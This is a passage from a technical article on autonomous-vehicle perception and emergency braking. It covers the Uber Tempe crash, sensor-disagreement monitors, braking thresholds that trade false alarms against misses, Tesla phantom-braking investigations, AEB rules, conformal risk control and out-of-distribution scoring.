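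The software was designed to brake after the delay as hard as Uber's limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It did the latter 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

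The earlier prediction errors contributed more to the collision than action suppression did. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum. Even if the car had started braking as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. To stop in time within those limits, it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that she was a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

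Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed below 10 mph in the others. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so real performance might have been worse. But a separate system allowed to brake would have given the car another chance to avoid the collision or reduce its speed after the main software failed.

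### What Uber changed

Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It removed the braking delay called action suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of a collision. It also quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase, to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no delay, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed to about 23 mph. Uber and Volvo also resolved the radar interference and agreed on which system's commands should take priority, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

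Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. This version identified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross. It started braking more than four seconds before that time and avoided her. Because the new software also classified her correctly, the simulation doesn't show whether keeping her track would have been enough without the correct classification. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew about.

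The company reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression. But when it resumed testing, it limited the cars to 25 mph, and by the time of the NTSB's report they were driving only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The company's finding is therefore weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph, the top speed in Tempe.

### Tracking objects without knowing what they are

A tracker doesn't need to know what an object is to estimate its motion. In a simple version, it predicts the next position from the last position *x* and velocity *v*, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement *z*:

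$$\hat{x} = x + v\,\Delta t, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + K(z - \hat{x})$$

Here Δ*t* is the time between measurements, and *K* is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. Neither formula uses the object's label, so the software can store the label separately and change it without discarding the estimated motion.

Keeping the earlier positions matters because velocity estimates take time to become accurate. Suppose each measured position has a typical error of 0.3 metres. Two measurements 0.1 seconds apart then give a speed with an error of about 4 m/s, which is too large to detect the motion of a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s. Over a full second, the error falls to about 0.4 m/s, which is small enough to detect it. In Tempe, the label changed several times within 1.1 seconds, so the software kept restarting its estimate before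 it had enough data.

Software can also predict the motion of unknown objects, for example by assuming that they will keep their current velocity, with more uncertainty further into the future. An unknown object 5 metres to the side of the car's path and approaching it at 1.4 m/s would reach it in about 3.6 seconds. The car could slow down well before the software had classified the object as a bicycle or a pedestrian.

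These changes introduce new errors. A tracker can attach one object's history to another, for example when a pedestrian walks past a parked bicycle. Measurement noise can also make a bush appear to move towards the road. Such errors will probably cause some unnecessary braking, and how much of it a designer should accept depends on how harmful it is compared with missing an obstacle.

*Savvy* (Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, 2024) proposes a system in which the car acts on a rough answer when there is no time for a detailed one. The car would first register an elephant as an object and start braking, then use any remaining time to identify it. A supervisory controller would set the deadlines and take over if the neural networks missed them. The proposal has no test results. A possible weakness is that an early rough label helps only if the rest of the system responds to it cautiously.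 In the Tempe crash, Uber's software labelled the pedestrian "other" 5.2 seconds before impact, but because of that label it predicted no movement.

### Monitors that look for contradictions

An agreement rule discards an obstacle when only one sensor reports it. A monitor can instead treat that disagreement as a sign of an error. In the example with independent sensors, exactly one sensor reports an obstacle in 26% of cases with an obstacle present, but in only about 3% of cases with a clear road.

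In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) built a monitor that compares the outputs of the camera, lidar, radar and fusion software without needing information about how any of them works. It runs three tests on each of six pairs of outputs, or 18 in total. These check whether both outputs contain the same number of obstacles in the area that both cover, whether matched obstacles are within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether their labels agree. Another version also compares outputs from consecutive moments, after allowing for how far each object should have moved.

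A failed test shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one, so the monitor combines the results of different tests. If the camera disagrees with both the radar and the lidar, while those two agree, the camera is the most likely to be wrong. One method the researchers tried represents the possible faults and test results as a network of probabilities and searches for the most probable set of faults.

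The monitor was evaluated in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which runs separate detectors for each type of sensor and fuses their results probabilistically. The ten scenarios included a recreation of the overturned-truck crash in Taiwan. A simple rule that raised an alarm after any failed test correctly judged whether anything was wrong 89% of the time. The best method that also compared consecutive moments reached 93%. Each test set had only about 160 samples, so the difference could be partly chance.

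Identifying the particular fault was harder. With single-moment tests, the probabilistic method had an accuracy of 93% but a recall of only 67%, so it missed a third of the faults. Accuracy can still be high because most possible faults are absent at any given moment, and each one the monitor correctly leaves out counts as a correct answer. Its precision was 85%, so about one in seven of the faults it reported wasn't real.

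In another simulation, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s, or 19 mph, and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Antonante and colleagues repeated the scenario ten times in different light and weather. The alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms.

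The warning was long because the car was moving slowly. At 8.4 m/s, a car covers about 60 metres in 7.19 seconds. At 33 m/s, as at Williston, it covers that distance in 1.8 seconds and needs 5.5 seconds to stop at the same braking rate. Radar can detect a truck well beyond 60 metres, but the deer test doesn't show how early the monitor would respond to a truck.

The monitor also reported no failure for a few metres in the middle of the deer scenario. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but neither the lidar nor the camera detected it. Because their outputs were consistent, no test failed. Antonante and colleagues suggest that an improved test could account for the fact that an object leaving one sensor's view is unlikely to have disappeared. That would help with a deer that the radar had already detected, but not with a trailer that every sensor had missed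 from the start.

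## Choosing between false alarms and missed obstacles

Even with good sensors and a good tracker, the software has to decide whether to brake when the evidence is uncertain. A short calculation that weighs the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed obstacles gives a threshold for braking, but this threshold is far lower than the one production cars appear to use.

### The braking threshold

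Let *p* be the probability that a real obstacle is in the car's path, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of hitting it, and $C_{\text{FA}}$ the cost of braking for nothing. If the car doesn't brake, the expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. If it brakes, the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{FA}}$, assuming that braking always prevents the collision and costs nothing when the obstacle is real. Braking is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)\,C_{\text{FA}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, or

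$$p > \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a false alarm and a miss were equally bad, the car should brake when the probability of an obstacle is above 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the car should brake even when there is a 99.8% chance that the road is clear.

One problem is that the software can only estimate *p*. Engineers call its estimates calibrated if they match how often the obstacles turn out to be real. For example, one in a thousand of the cases given a probability of 0.1% should be real. Checking this takes a lot of data, because 10,000 such cases would contain only about ten real obstacles. Nobody can check calibration for a kind of obstacle that has never appeared in the data.

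Calibration on familiar images also doesn't carry over reliably to unfamiliar ones. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, trained a model on 21,831 street images to estimate the probability that a box drawn by a detector contains a real object. On other images from the same collection, the estimates were off by an average of only 0.11 percentage points. On foggy images from a different collection, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability of about 9.1% contained real objects. A car using those estimates would have discarded some objects it should have kept.

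The other problem is the number of ordinary frames. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million frames produces a false alarm about every nine hours. Suppose a real emergency comes up once in 1,000 hours. The car would then brake for nothing 108 times for each real emergency, although its software was right about 99.9999% of the empty frames. (False alarms tend to come in bursts, since a misleading shadow lasts for many frames, so the number of separate braking events would be somewhat lower.)

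If a collision does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, even 108 false alarms for each avoided collision would be worth accepting. But few drivers would put up with a car that brakes hard for no reason every nine hours. If they switch the system off, it can't prevent any collisions, so the calculation has to include that loss in the harm done by false alarms. The hundredth false alarm may therefore do much more harm than the first.

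### The price of waiting

Software can reduce false alarms by waiting for more frames, but the car keeps moving in the meantime. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at *a* needs $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 33 m/s (74 mph) and 7 m/s², that is 78 metres, plus 33 metres for every second the software waits before braking.

If the car starts braking *t* seconds after the last moment at which it could have stopped in time, it hits a stationary obstacle at a speed of $\sqrt{2avt}$, as long as it brakes at all before the impact. At 33 m/s this gives:

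| Delay | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 24 mph |
| 0.5 s | 34 mph |
| 1 s | 48 mph |
| 2 s | 68 mph |

The first quarter of a second does the most harm. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe was a deliberate wait of this kind.

Carmakers have traditionally made automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems wait quite long before braking. *Vision Zero*, a proposal from Mobileye (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), states that these systems start braking no more than two seconds before the predicted collision. At 33 m/s, a stationary obstacle is then 66 metres away, so a car braking at 7 m/s² would still hit it at 29 mph. If the system waits until one second before, the impact speed is 56 mph.

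### Warnings and light braking

A car can also respond in steps. In its Williston report, NHTSA described AEB as combining three functions: a warning; brake assist, which adds force when the driver brakes too weakly; and automatic braking if the driver does nothing. A false warning does much less harm than false hard braking, so the car can warn on weaker evidence. In general, a response is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that something is there, exceeds $C/(C+B)$, where *C* is the harm the response does if nothing is there and *B* is the harm it avoids if something is. If light braking does a fiftieth as much harm as hard braking and avoids a fifth as much, its threshold is about 0.0001, a tenth of the threshold for hard braking.

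Braking lightly while the software decides also shortens the stopping distance. Suppose the decision takes one second. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² during that second and at 7 m/s² afterwards, it stops within 101 metres. If it keeps its speed during that second, it needs 111 metres, and would hit an obstacle 101 metres away at about 27 mph. A warning doesn't slow the car unless the driver responds, and the driver at Williston had done nothing for almost two minutes.

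Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to build the whole system around early, mild braking. They would limit how quickly the braking force builds up (the jerk), so that the driver isn't jolted and the car behind has time to react. Because false alarms would then be less dangerous, engineers could set the system to miss fewer vehicles and let it work at higher speeds. Mobileye forecast that this would eliminate about 99% of rear-end crashes, but the company sells such systems, and the first version covered only vehicles ahead in the lane. Unnecessary braking can also annoy many people even when it is mild, as Tesla found.

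### Phantom braking in Teslas

In February 2022, NHTSA (2022) opened investigation PE22-002 into unexpected braking in 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. By 4 May, when NHTSA asked Tesla for information, the number had risen to 758.

NHTSA (2026) closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars, with 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla. Excluding duplicates, there were about 25,900 reports, or one for every 27 cars. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many said the braking happened in sunshine on roads with shadows. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override it.

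The braking came from the cruise control and Autopilot software, and NHTSA treated it as separate from AEB. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but NHTSA didn't name the switch as the cause. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 to address unexpected braking, and the number of reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA noted that complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, so these numbers don't measure how often the cars braked unexpectedly.

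The agency found no crashes or injuries and closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", adding its usual caveat that it had not ruled out a defect. If each report were an independent trial, zero crashes in 25,900 would put the chance of a crash below roughly 1 in 8,600 per event. This estimate is rough because complaints aren't a random sample and drivers cut many of the events short. Slowing by 15 mph in two seconds is also only about half as hard as emergency braking. Still, the false alarms seem to have caused much more annoyance and loss of trust than physical harm.

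False braking in heavy trucks may be more dangerous. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2023 after 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks, some of which had stopped completely in a travel lane. According to *NHTSA*, an article on the trucking news site Land Line, the case was still open in November 2026. Overdrive's *AEBs ready for prime time?* puts the number of trucks under investigation at about 250,000.

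### How often AEB brakes for nothing

The best public field data on AEB are fairly old. In *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018) followed 1,021 model-year 2015 Cadillacs for a year and nearly 12 million miles. Automatic braking or brake assist activated 1.04 times per 10,000 miles. Activations above 10 mph that lasted at least 0.16 seconds occurred only 0.31 times per 10,000 miles, and most involved light braking or brake assist alone.

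The study did not separate justified activations from false ones, but even if every activation had been false, there would have been only one in about 9,600 miles. A false alarm every nine hours, at an average of 40 mph, would be one in 370 miles, 26 times as many. Flannagan and colleagues looked for false activations indirectly, by searching for places where the system had activated repeatedly. They found 55 such places, mostly in driveways and car parks at low speed, and none had activations from more than one car. Drivers kept full automatic braking switched on for 96% of their driving time, which suggests that they tolerate a system that rarely intervenes.

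*Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, first ran a new braking model for 10 million km without connecting it to the brakes. Company reviewers judged more than 100 activations correct for each false one. They looked only at moments when the model had activated, so this ratio doesn't measure misses. With the brakes connected, the fleet drove 35% further per accident than with the older rule-based system, but Li Auto published no absolute numbers. The share of correct activations, above 99%, suggests a far more cautious setting than a threshold of 0.001, although that share is an average and the threshold concerns only the most doubtful cases.

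Crossing vehicles make the choice harder. In simulations in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), a backup braking system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a vehicle ahead. When vehicles crossed the car's path, it missed 8,387 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, or 24%. It also braked in 799 of 71,497 crossing trials, or 1.1%, in which no braking was needed. The designers accepted the misses to keep false alarms low, because they expected the main driving system to handle any crossing vehicle that stayed visible for long enough. Even a 1.1% false alarm rate could make most of the system's braking unnecessary on the road. If a car met 1,000 harmless crossing vehicles for each one on a collision course, it would brake unnecessarily about 15 times for each correct intervention.

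The trade-off depends on the probability threshold and also on how close to the car's path an obstacle must be before the system reacts. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), adding emergency braking to a learned driving model reduced collisions from 77 to 28 in 300 simulated drives. The system reacted only to obstacles within 1.3 metres to the side of the path, and some of the remaining collisions involved obstacles that entered this strip too late. With a 2-metre limit and relaxed obstacle outlines, the system detected most of these obstacles earlier but also braked when it didn't need to. The extra 0.7 metres would give only 0.14 seconds more warning of a truck crossing at 11 mph, as at Delray Beach.

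### The dispute over false braking

Carmakers argue that strict AEB rules will cause crashes. In May 2024, NHTSA required AEB on all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. In tests, the car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US trade group, petitioned against the rule, writing that it "will induce new incremental rear-end collisions" (quoted in Automotive News, *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say*, 2024). According to the Alliance's simulations, the car must respond within 0.35 seconds in one pedestrian test, faster than a driver following behind could. Toyota added that at higher speeds the system must brake earlier, before it is clear what the driver ahead intends to do.

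NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that these arguments were largely speculative, since the petitioners had no data showing that false braking would increase. But NHTSA had no such data either, and acknowledged that it could not quantify how often false braking happens. It assumed that the rate would stay the same. Its stronger argument was that the rule would be worthwhile even if false braking increased. It estimated the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, so additional crashes would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the rule stopped being worthwhile. NHTSA also pointed out that carmakers have already recalled cars for false AEB activation because of the risk of rear-end collisions. These recalls support both the carmakers' view that the danger is real and NHTSA's view that recalls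 can deal with it.

The opposite complaint is that designers have worried too much about false braking and accepted too many misses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked for a major supplier, wrote that an extremely low false-positive rate came with "a much higher false negative rate". In a footnote to its Williston report, NHTSA noted that the classification software in the Tesla and comparable cars was designed to avoid false braking. Concern about false braking had also helped keep crossing-path braking out of production in the years before the crash.

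The Alliance sued in January 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the Alliance's president welcomed the delay and warned that the rule would make cars brake unpredictably unless it was changed substantially. The tests show that current cars still miss obstacles, but they don't show that fixing this would cause more false braking.

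### Building the costs into training

If a miss is *w* times as bad as a false alarm, engineers can multiply the penalty for a miss by *w* during training. A well-trained network then gives a possible obstacle whose true probability is *p* a score of $wp/(wp+1-p)$, which passes 50% when *p* passes $1/(1+w)$, the same threshold as for braking. Like giving more weight to rare categories, this weighting adds no information about the obstacles. Taylor and colleagues found that separately weighted models did no better than a single model with an adjustable threshold.

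*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) trained a whole network to produce few false positives at a fixed miss rate. This reduced the false-positive rate by 23 to 42% on average in images of tumours, but nobody has shown the same gain for driving.

More data can reduce both errors. Wang and colleagues compared several training methods in 2,000 simulated accidents and 6,000 harmless but misleading scenes. Both scores run up to 100, and a higher second score means less braking for nothing:

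| Method | Collision avoidance | Freedom from false braking |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| Labelled data only | 47.9 | 92.7 |
| Noisy Student | 62.4 | 85.7 |
| Li Auto's method | 67.8 | 97.7 |

Noisy Student, in which one network labels new data to train another, avoided more collisions but also braked unnecessarily more often. Li Auto's method also used automatic labels, but threw out confident "brake" labels when a simple calculation showed that a collision was more than ten seconds away. This both avoided more collisions and reduced unnecessary braking. But the model's input is a list of tracked objects with their positions and speeds, so it can't brake for a trailer that the perception software has left off the list.

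### Setting a limit on misses

Conformal risk control avoids putting a price on each error. The designer chooses an acceptable average miss rate α, and the method finds a confidence threshold that meets it. It needs *n* labelled images that played no part in training. For each possible threshold τ, the software calculates $\hat R(\tau)$, the average share of objects missed per image, and picks the highest threshold that satisfies

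$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra $1/(n+1)$ allows for the worst case, in which the system misses everything in the next image. With a limit of 20%, the measured miss rate must be no more than 19.2% for 100 images, or 12% for ten.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning the new image could equally well have been any of the *n* + 1 images, as if someone had shuffled them. The new image's expected miss rate is then the average over all of them, which the formula keeps below α. The method works with any detector, even if the network's scores aren't calibrated.

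*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) applied this to the confidence threshold of object detectors, and Taylor and colleagues tested that step on road images in bad weather. They used YOLOv8x, a standard detector, without retraining it, and set the limit at 20%:

| Test images | Source of the threshold | Objects missed | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | All weather together | 25.1% | Not given |
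| Fog, rain, snow or sand | Same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| Night | Clear days | 28–36% | Not given |
| Night | Night | Within the 20% limit | 43–117 |

The method kept the miss rate within the chosen limit only when the calibration images matched the test images. At night, keeping misses to one in five produced as many as 117 false boxes per image. Most of these boxes would lie outside the car's path, and a tracker would drop many of them, so the car wouldn't brake for every one. But the later stages would still have many boxes to sort through 30 times a second. Using a separate threshold for each kind of weather also requires the car to recognize the weather, and the team's camera-based software couldn't reliably identify fog.

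A new kind of object breaks exchangeability more severely than fog does. If no calibration image contains an overturned truck, a frame with one is not a random draw from the same pool, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it. A version of the bound for changed conditions adds a term for how much the new images differ from the calibration images, but nobody can calculate that term for an object that hasn't turned up yet.

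Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies only to the average. If crossing trailers make up one in 1,000 of the objects in the calibration images, missing all of them adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate. A lower threshold also can't recover an object if the detector draws no box for it. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, 11 to 18% of objects had no matching box even at the detector's minimum score of 0.001.

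## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A closed-set classifier gives even a strange object a familiar label, so some methods also score how much an input differs from the training data. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training examples, either because it shows a new kind of object or a known kind in an unfamiliar view. When the score passes a threshold, the software flags the input, whatever label the classifier gave it. Classifying the known categories while rejecting everything else is called open-set recognition.

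### Scores from the network's output

The simplest score is the largest softmax share, $\max_k p_k$, which every classifier already calculates. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated an image as unfamiliar if this share was low. This can work even if the classifier is confident on unfamiliar images, because the score only has to rank familiar images above them. The paper's classifier for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but real digits usually got even higher shares.

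AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this ranking. It is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. The method's AUROC was 90% for distinguishing digits from noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it was 95% for distinguishing those photographs from photographs of other scenes. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a hard-to-beat baseline.

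Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept the level by using the energy score:

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A high energy marks an input as unfamiliar. It is easier to compare the log-sum-exp, which is the energy without the minus sign and is high for familiar inputs:

| Logits | Largest share | Log-sum-exp |
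|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 70.5% | 4.35 |
| 11, 13, 14 | 70.5% | 14.35 |
| −6, −4, −3 | 70.5% | −2.65 |

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a picture of a house number a softmax score of 99% and a familiar photograph 100%. The log-sum-exp values, 7.11 and 11.19, were much easier to tell apart. They then tested both the softmax and energy scores on six collections of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones. On average, the softmax score wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images and the energy score 33%. The energy score did worse on pictures of textures, however, with an AUROC of 85.2% compared with 88.5% for softmax.

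Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images. However, the usual training penalty depends only on the softmax shares, so it is the same for all three rows of the table. Familiar images tend to get a higher log-sum-exp in experiments, but the penalty doesn't guarantee this. Energy can also fail on the scaled-up inputs that Hein and colleagues analysed. If the largest logit keeps growing as the input is scaled up, so does the log-sum-exp, and a meaningless image is scored as extremely familiar.

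### Distance from the known categories

The features behind the logits can also show how far an image is from the training examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the average features $\mu_c$ of each category and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary within categories. Their score for an image with features *f(x)* is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category:

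$$M(x) = \max_c\,-(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix gives a deviation more weight when the feature normally varies little. Suppose one feature typically varies by 2 units within a category and another varies independently by 0.5. An image that differs from the average by 2 units on the first feature alone has a squared distance of 1, compared with 16 if the same difference is on the second feature alone.

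With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the softmax score rejected 32% of house-number pictures and the plain Mahalanobis score rejected 55%. The Mahalanobis rate rose to 96% after the researchers adjusted each image slightly to raise its score and included distances from earlier layers of the network. Since earlier layers respond to simple patterns, this method may work best when the unfamiliar images differ in style, whereas an unfamiliar object on a road has the same lighting and camera as everything around it.

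OpenMax also uses distances, but uses them to add a category called "unknown". Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced it in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), arguing that the shares of the known categories shouldn't have to add up to one when unknown categories exist. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) calls it the first deep open-set classifier that needed no examples of unknown objects.

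*MetaMax* (2022), which proposes an improved version of OpenMax, describes how the original works. OpenMax first averages the logits of the training images in each category and measures how far each image lies from its category's average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances among the correctly classified images. The curve gives a new image a weight between 0 and 1 for how extreme its distance from a category's average is. OpenMax reduces the top few logits according to these weights and assigns the amount removed to "unknown".

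Suppose an image gets logits of 1 for vehicle, 3 for sign and 4 for background, but is unusually far from the sign and background averages. With weights of 0.8 for sign and 0.9 for background, a simplified version of the method removes 80% of the sign logit and 90% of the background logit, leaving 0.6 and 0.4. The total removed, 6, becomes the logit for "unknown", which then gets a softmax share of 98.5%.

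### Training on sample outliers

All these scores depend on features that the network learned for another purpose. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead trained detectors on a large auxiliary set of outliers, which are images outside the known categories. For a classifier, the total penalty is

$$L = L_{\text{familiar}} + \lambda L_{\text{outlier}}$$

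The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels. The second is lowest when the network gives every category an equal share for an outlier, and λ sets the weight of this second term. Hein and colleagues used a similar approach with noise images, but the outliers here are real pictures.

Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to energy by penalizing familiar images with a high energy and outliers with a low one. They took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing everything that also appeared in CIFAR. These are the average shares of unfamiliar test images that each version wrongly accepted:

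| | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.0% | 33.0% |
| Training with outliers | 8.5% | 3.3% |

Training with outliers helped far more than changing the score. However, a web collection of that size probably contains scenes and textures much like those in the test, so the test images were less unfamiliar than they seem. Developers of a driving system would typically choose outliers such as furniture or animals. They wouldn't include trucks, because the network has to recognize them, so this training doesn't directly teach the network to flag a truck in an odd position.

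### Noisy images and missing knowledge

A low softmax share can mean that the image is unclear (aleatoric uncertainty) or that the network has never learned about such an object (epistemic uncertainty). Corbière gives sun glare and raindrops as examples of the first, and a rickshaw or a snowy road as examples of the second. The share alone doesn't show which kind is present, just as a forecast of a 50% chance of rain doesn't show whether the forecaster is very sure of that figure or guessed it from too little data. More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

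Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal applied this distinction to deep networks for images in 2017. Their network estimated the noise in each pixel as an additional output. To estimate the uncertainty in the model itself, they ran the same image through the network repeatedly, switching off a different random set of its parts each time, and measured how much its outputs varied.

An ensemble does much the same with several separately trained networks. They tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to differ elsewhere, because each started from different random weights. Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. For two categories, it is one bit if they are equally likely and zero if one is certain. If $p_m$ are the shares from network *m* and $\bar p$ is their average over *M* networks, then

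$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

The average entropy of the individual networks estimates the uncertainty from noise, and the disagreement estimates the uncertainty from missing knowledge. Suppose four networks decide between "sky" and "truck":

| Each network's share for sky | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
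| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The average share is 50% in the first two rows, but only the second suggests that the networks haven't learned enough. In the last row, the ensemble raises no alarm even if the object is a truck. This can easily happen because networks trained on the same images share the same gaps. An ensemble of four networks also needs four times as much computing per frame as a single network. Corbière adds that recent studies still found the uncertainty estimates of such methods inadequate.

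### Unfamiliar objects in road scenes

A score for a whole image is of little use in traffic, because an obstacle such as a mattress on the road occupies only a small part of an otherwise ordinary scene. Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels that belong to objects outside the known categories. The simplest method calculates a softmax or energy score for each pixel. However, it can also flag the outlines of familiar things, because the model splits its probability between the two categories where ordinary areas such as road and pavement meet.

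Newer methods build on networks that divide the image into masks, or regions. Each mask *i* has a membership value $m_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel *x*, and a share $p_i(k)$ for every category *k*. A simple anomaly score is

$$A(x) = 1-\max_k\sum_i m_i(x)\,p_i(k)$$

A pixel's anomaly score is high when the pixel fits no mask of a known category. If a pixel on a mattress belongs 10% to a road mask and 5% to a car mask, its anomaly score is at least 0.90. Mask-based methods include Maskomaly, Mask2Anomaly and RbA, short for "rejected by all".

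Researchers usually test these scoring methods on two benchmarks, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. The Static part of Fishyscapes contains street scenes with objects pasted into them, and the Lost and Found part shows real objects on the road, many of them small. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track with conspicuous anomalies, such as animals or unusual vehicles, and one with smaller obstacles on the road.

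The softmax and Mahalanobis methods do badly on these tests. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) compares methods by F1*, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed objects and false detections, counting whole objects instead of pixels. The two older methods scored below 12 on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, where Mask2Anomaly scored 69.8. Success with small photographs of separate objects is therefore a poor guide to performance in street scenes.

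### Reading the pixel scores

Three measures are common for individual pixels. AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random ordinary one. The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of ordinary pixels that the software marks as anomalous when its threshold is set to find 95% of the anomalous ones. Liu and colleagues instead set their threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images missed. Average precision averages precision, the share of marked pixels that are anomalous, over all levels of recall.

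A low FPR95 can still mean many errors. In a two-megapixel image of ordinary road, a detector with an FPR95 of 5% wrongly marks 100,000 pixels. A box 30 cm wide and high, seen from 50 metres by a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, covers only about 144 pixels. If the detector finds 95% of these, or 137 pixels, fewer than one in 700 of the pixels it marks are on the box.

AUROC can make a method look even better. VL-Anomaly, the vision-language method from 2026, reached 98.7% on the Static validation images of Fishyscapes, with an FPR95 of 2.3%. An AUROC of 98.7% means that, on average, 1.3% of ordinary pixels score higher than an anomalous one. In a two-megapixel image, that is about 26,000 pixels. When anomalies are small, such errors lower average precision much more than they lower AUROC.

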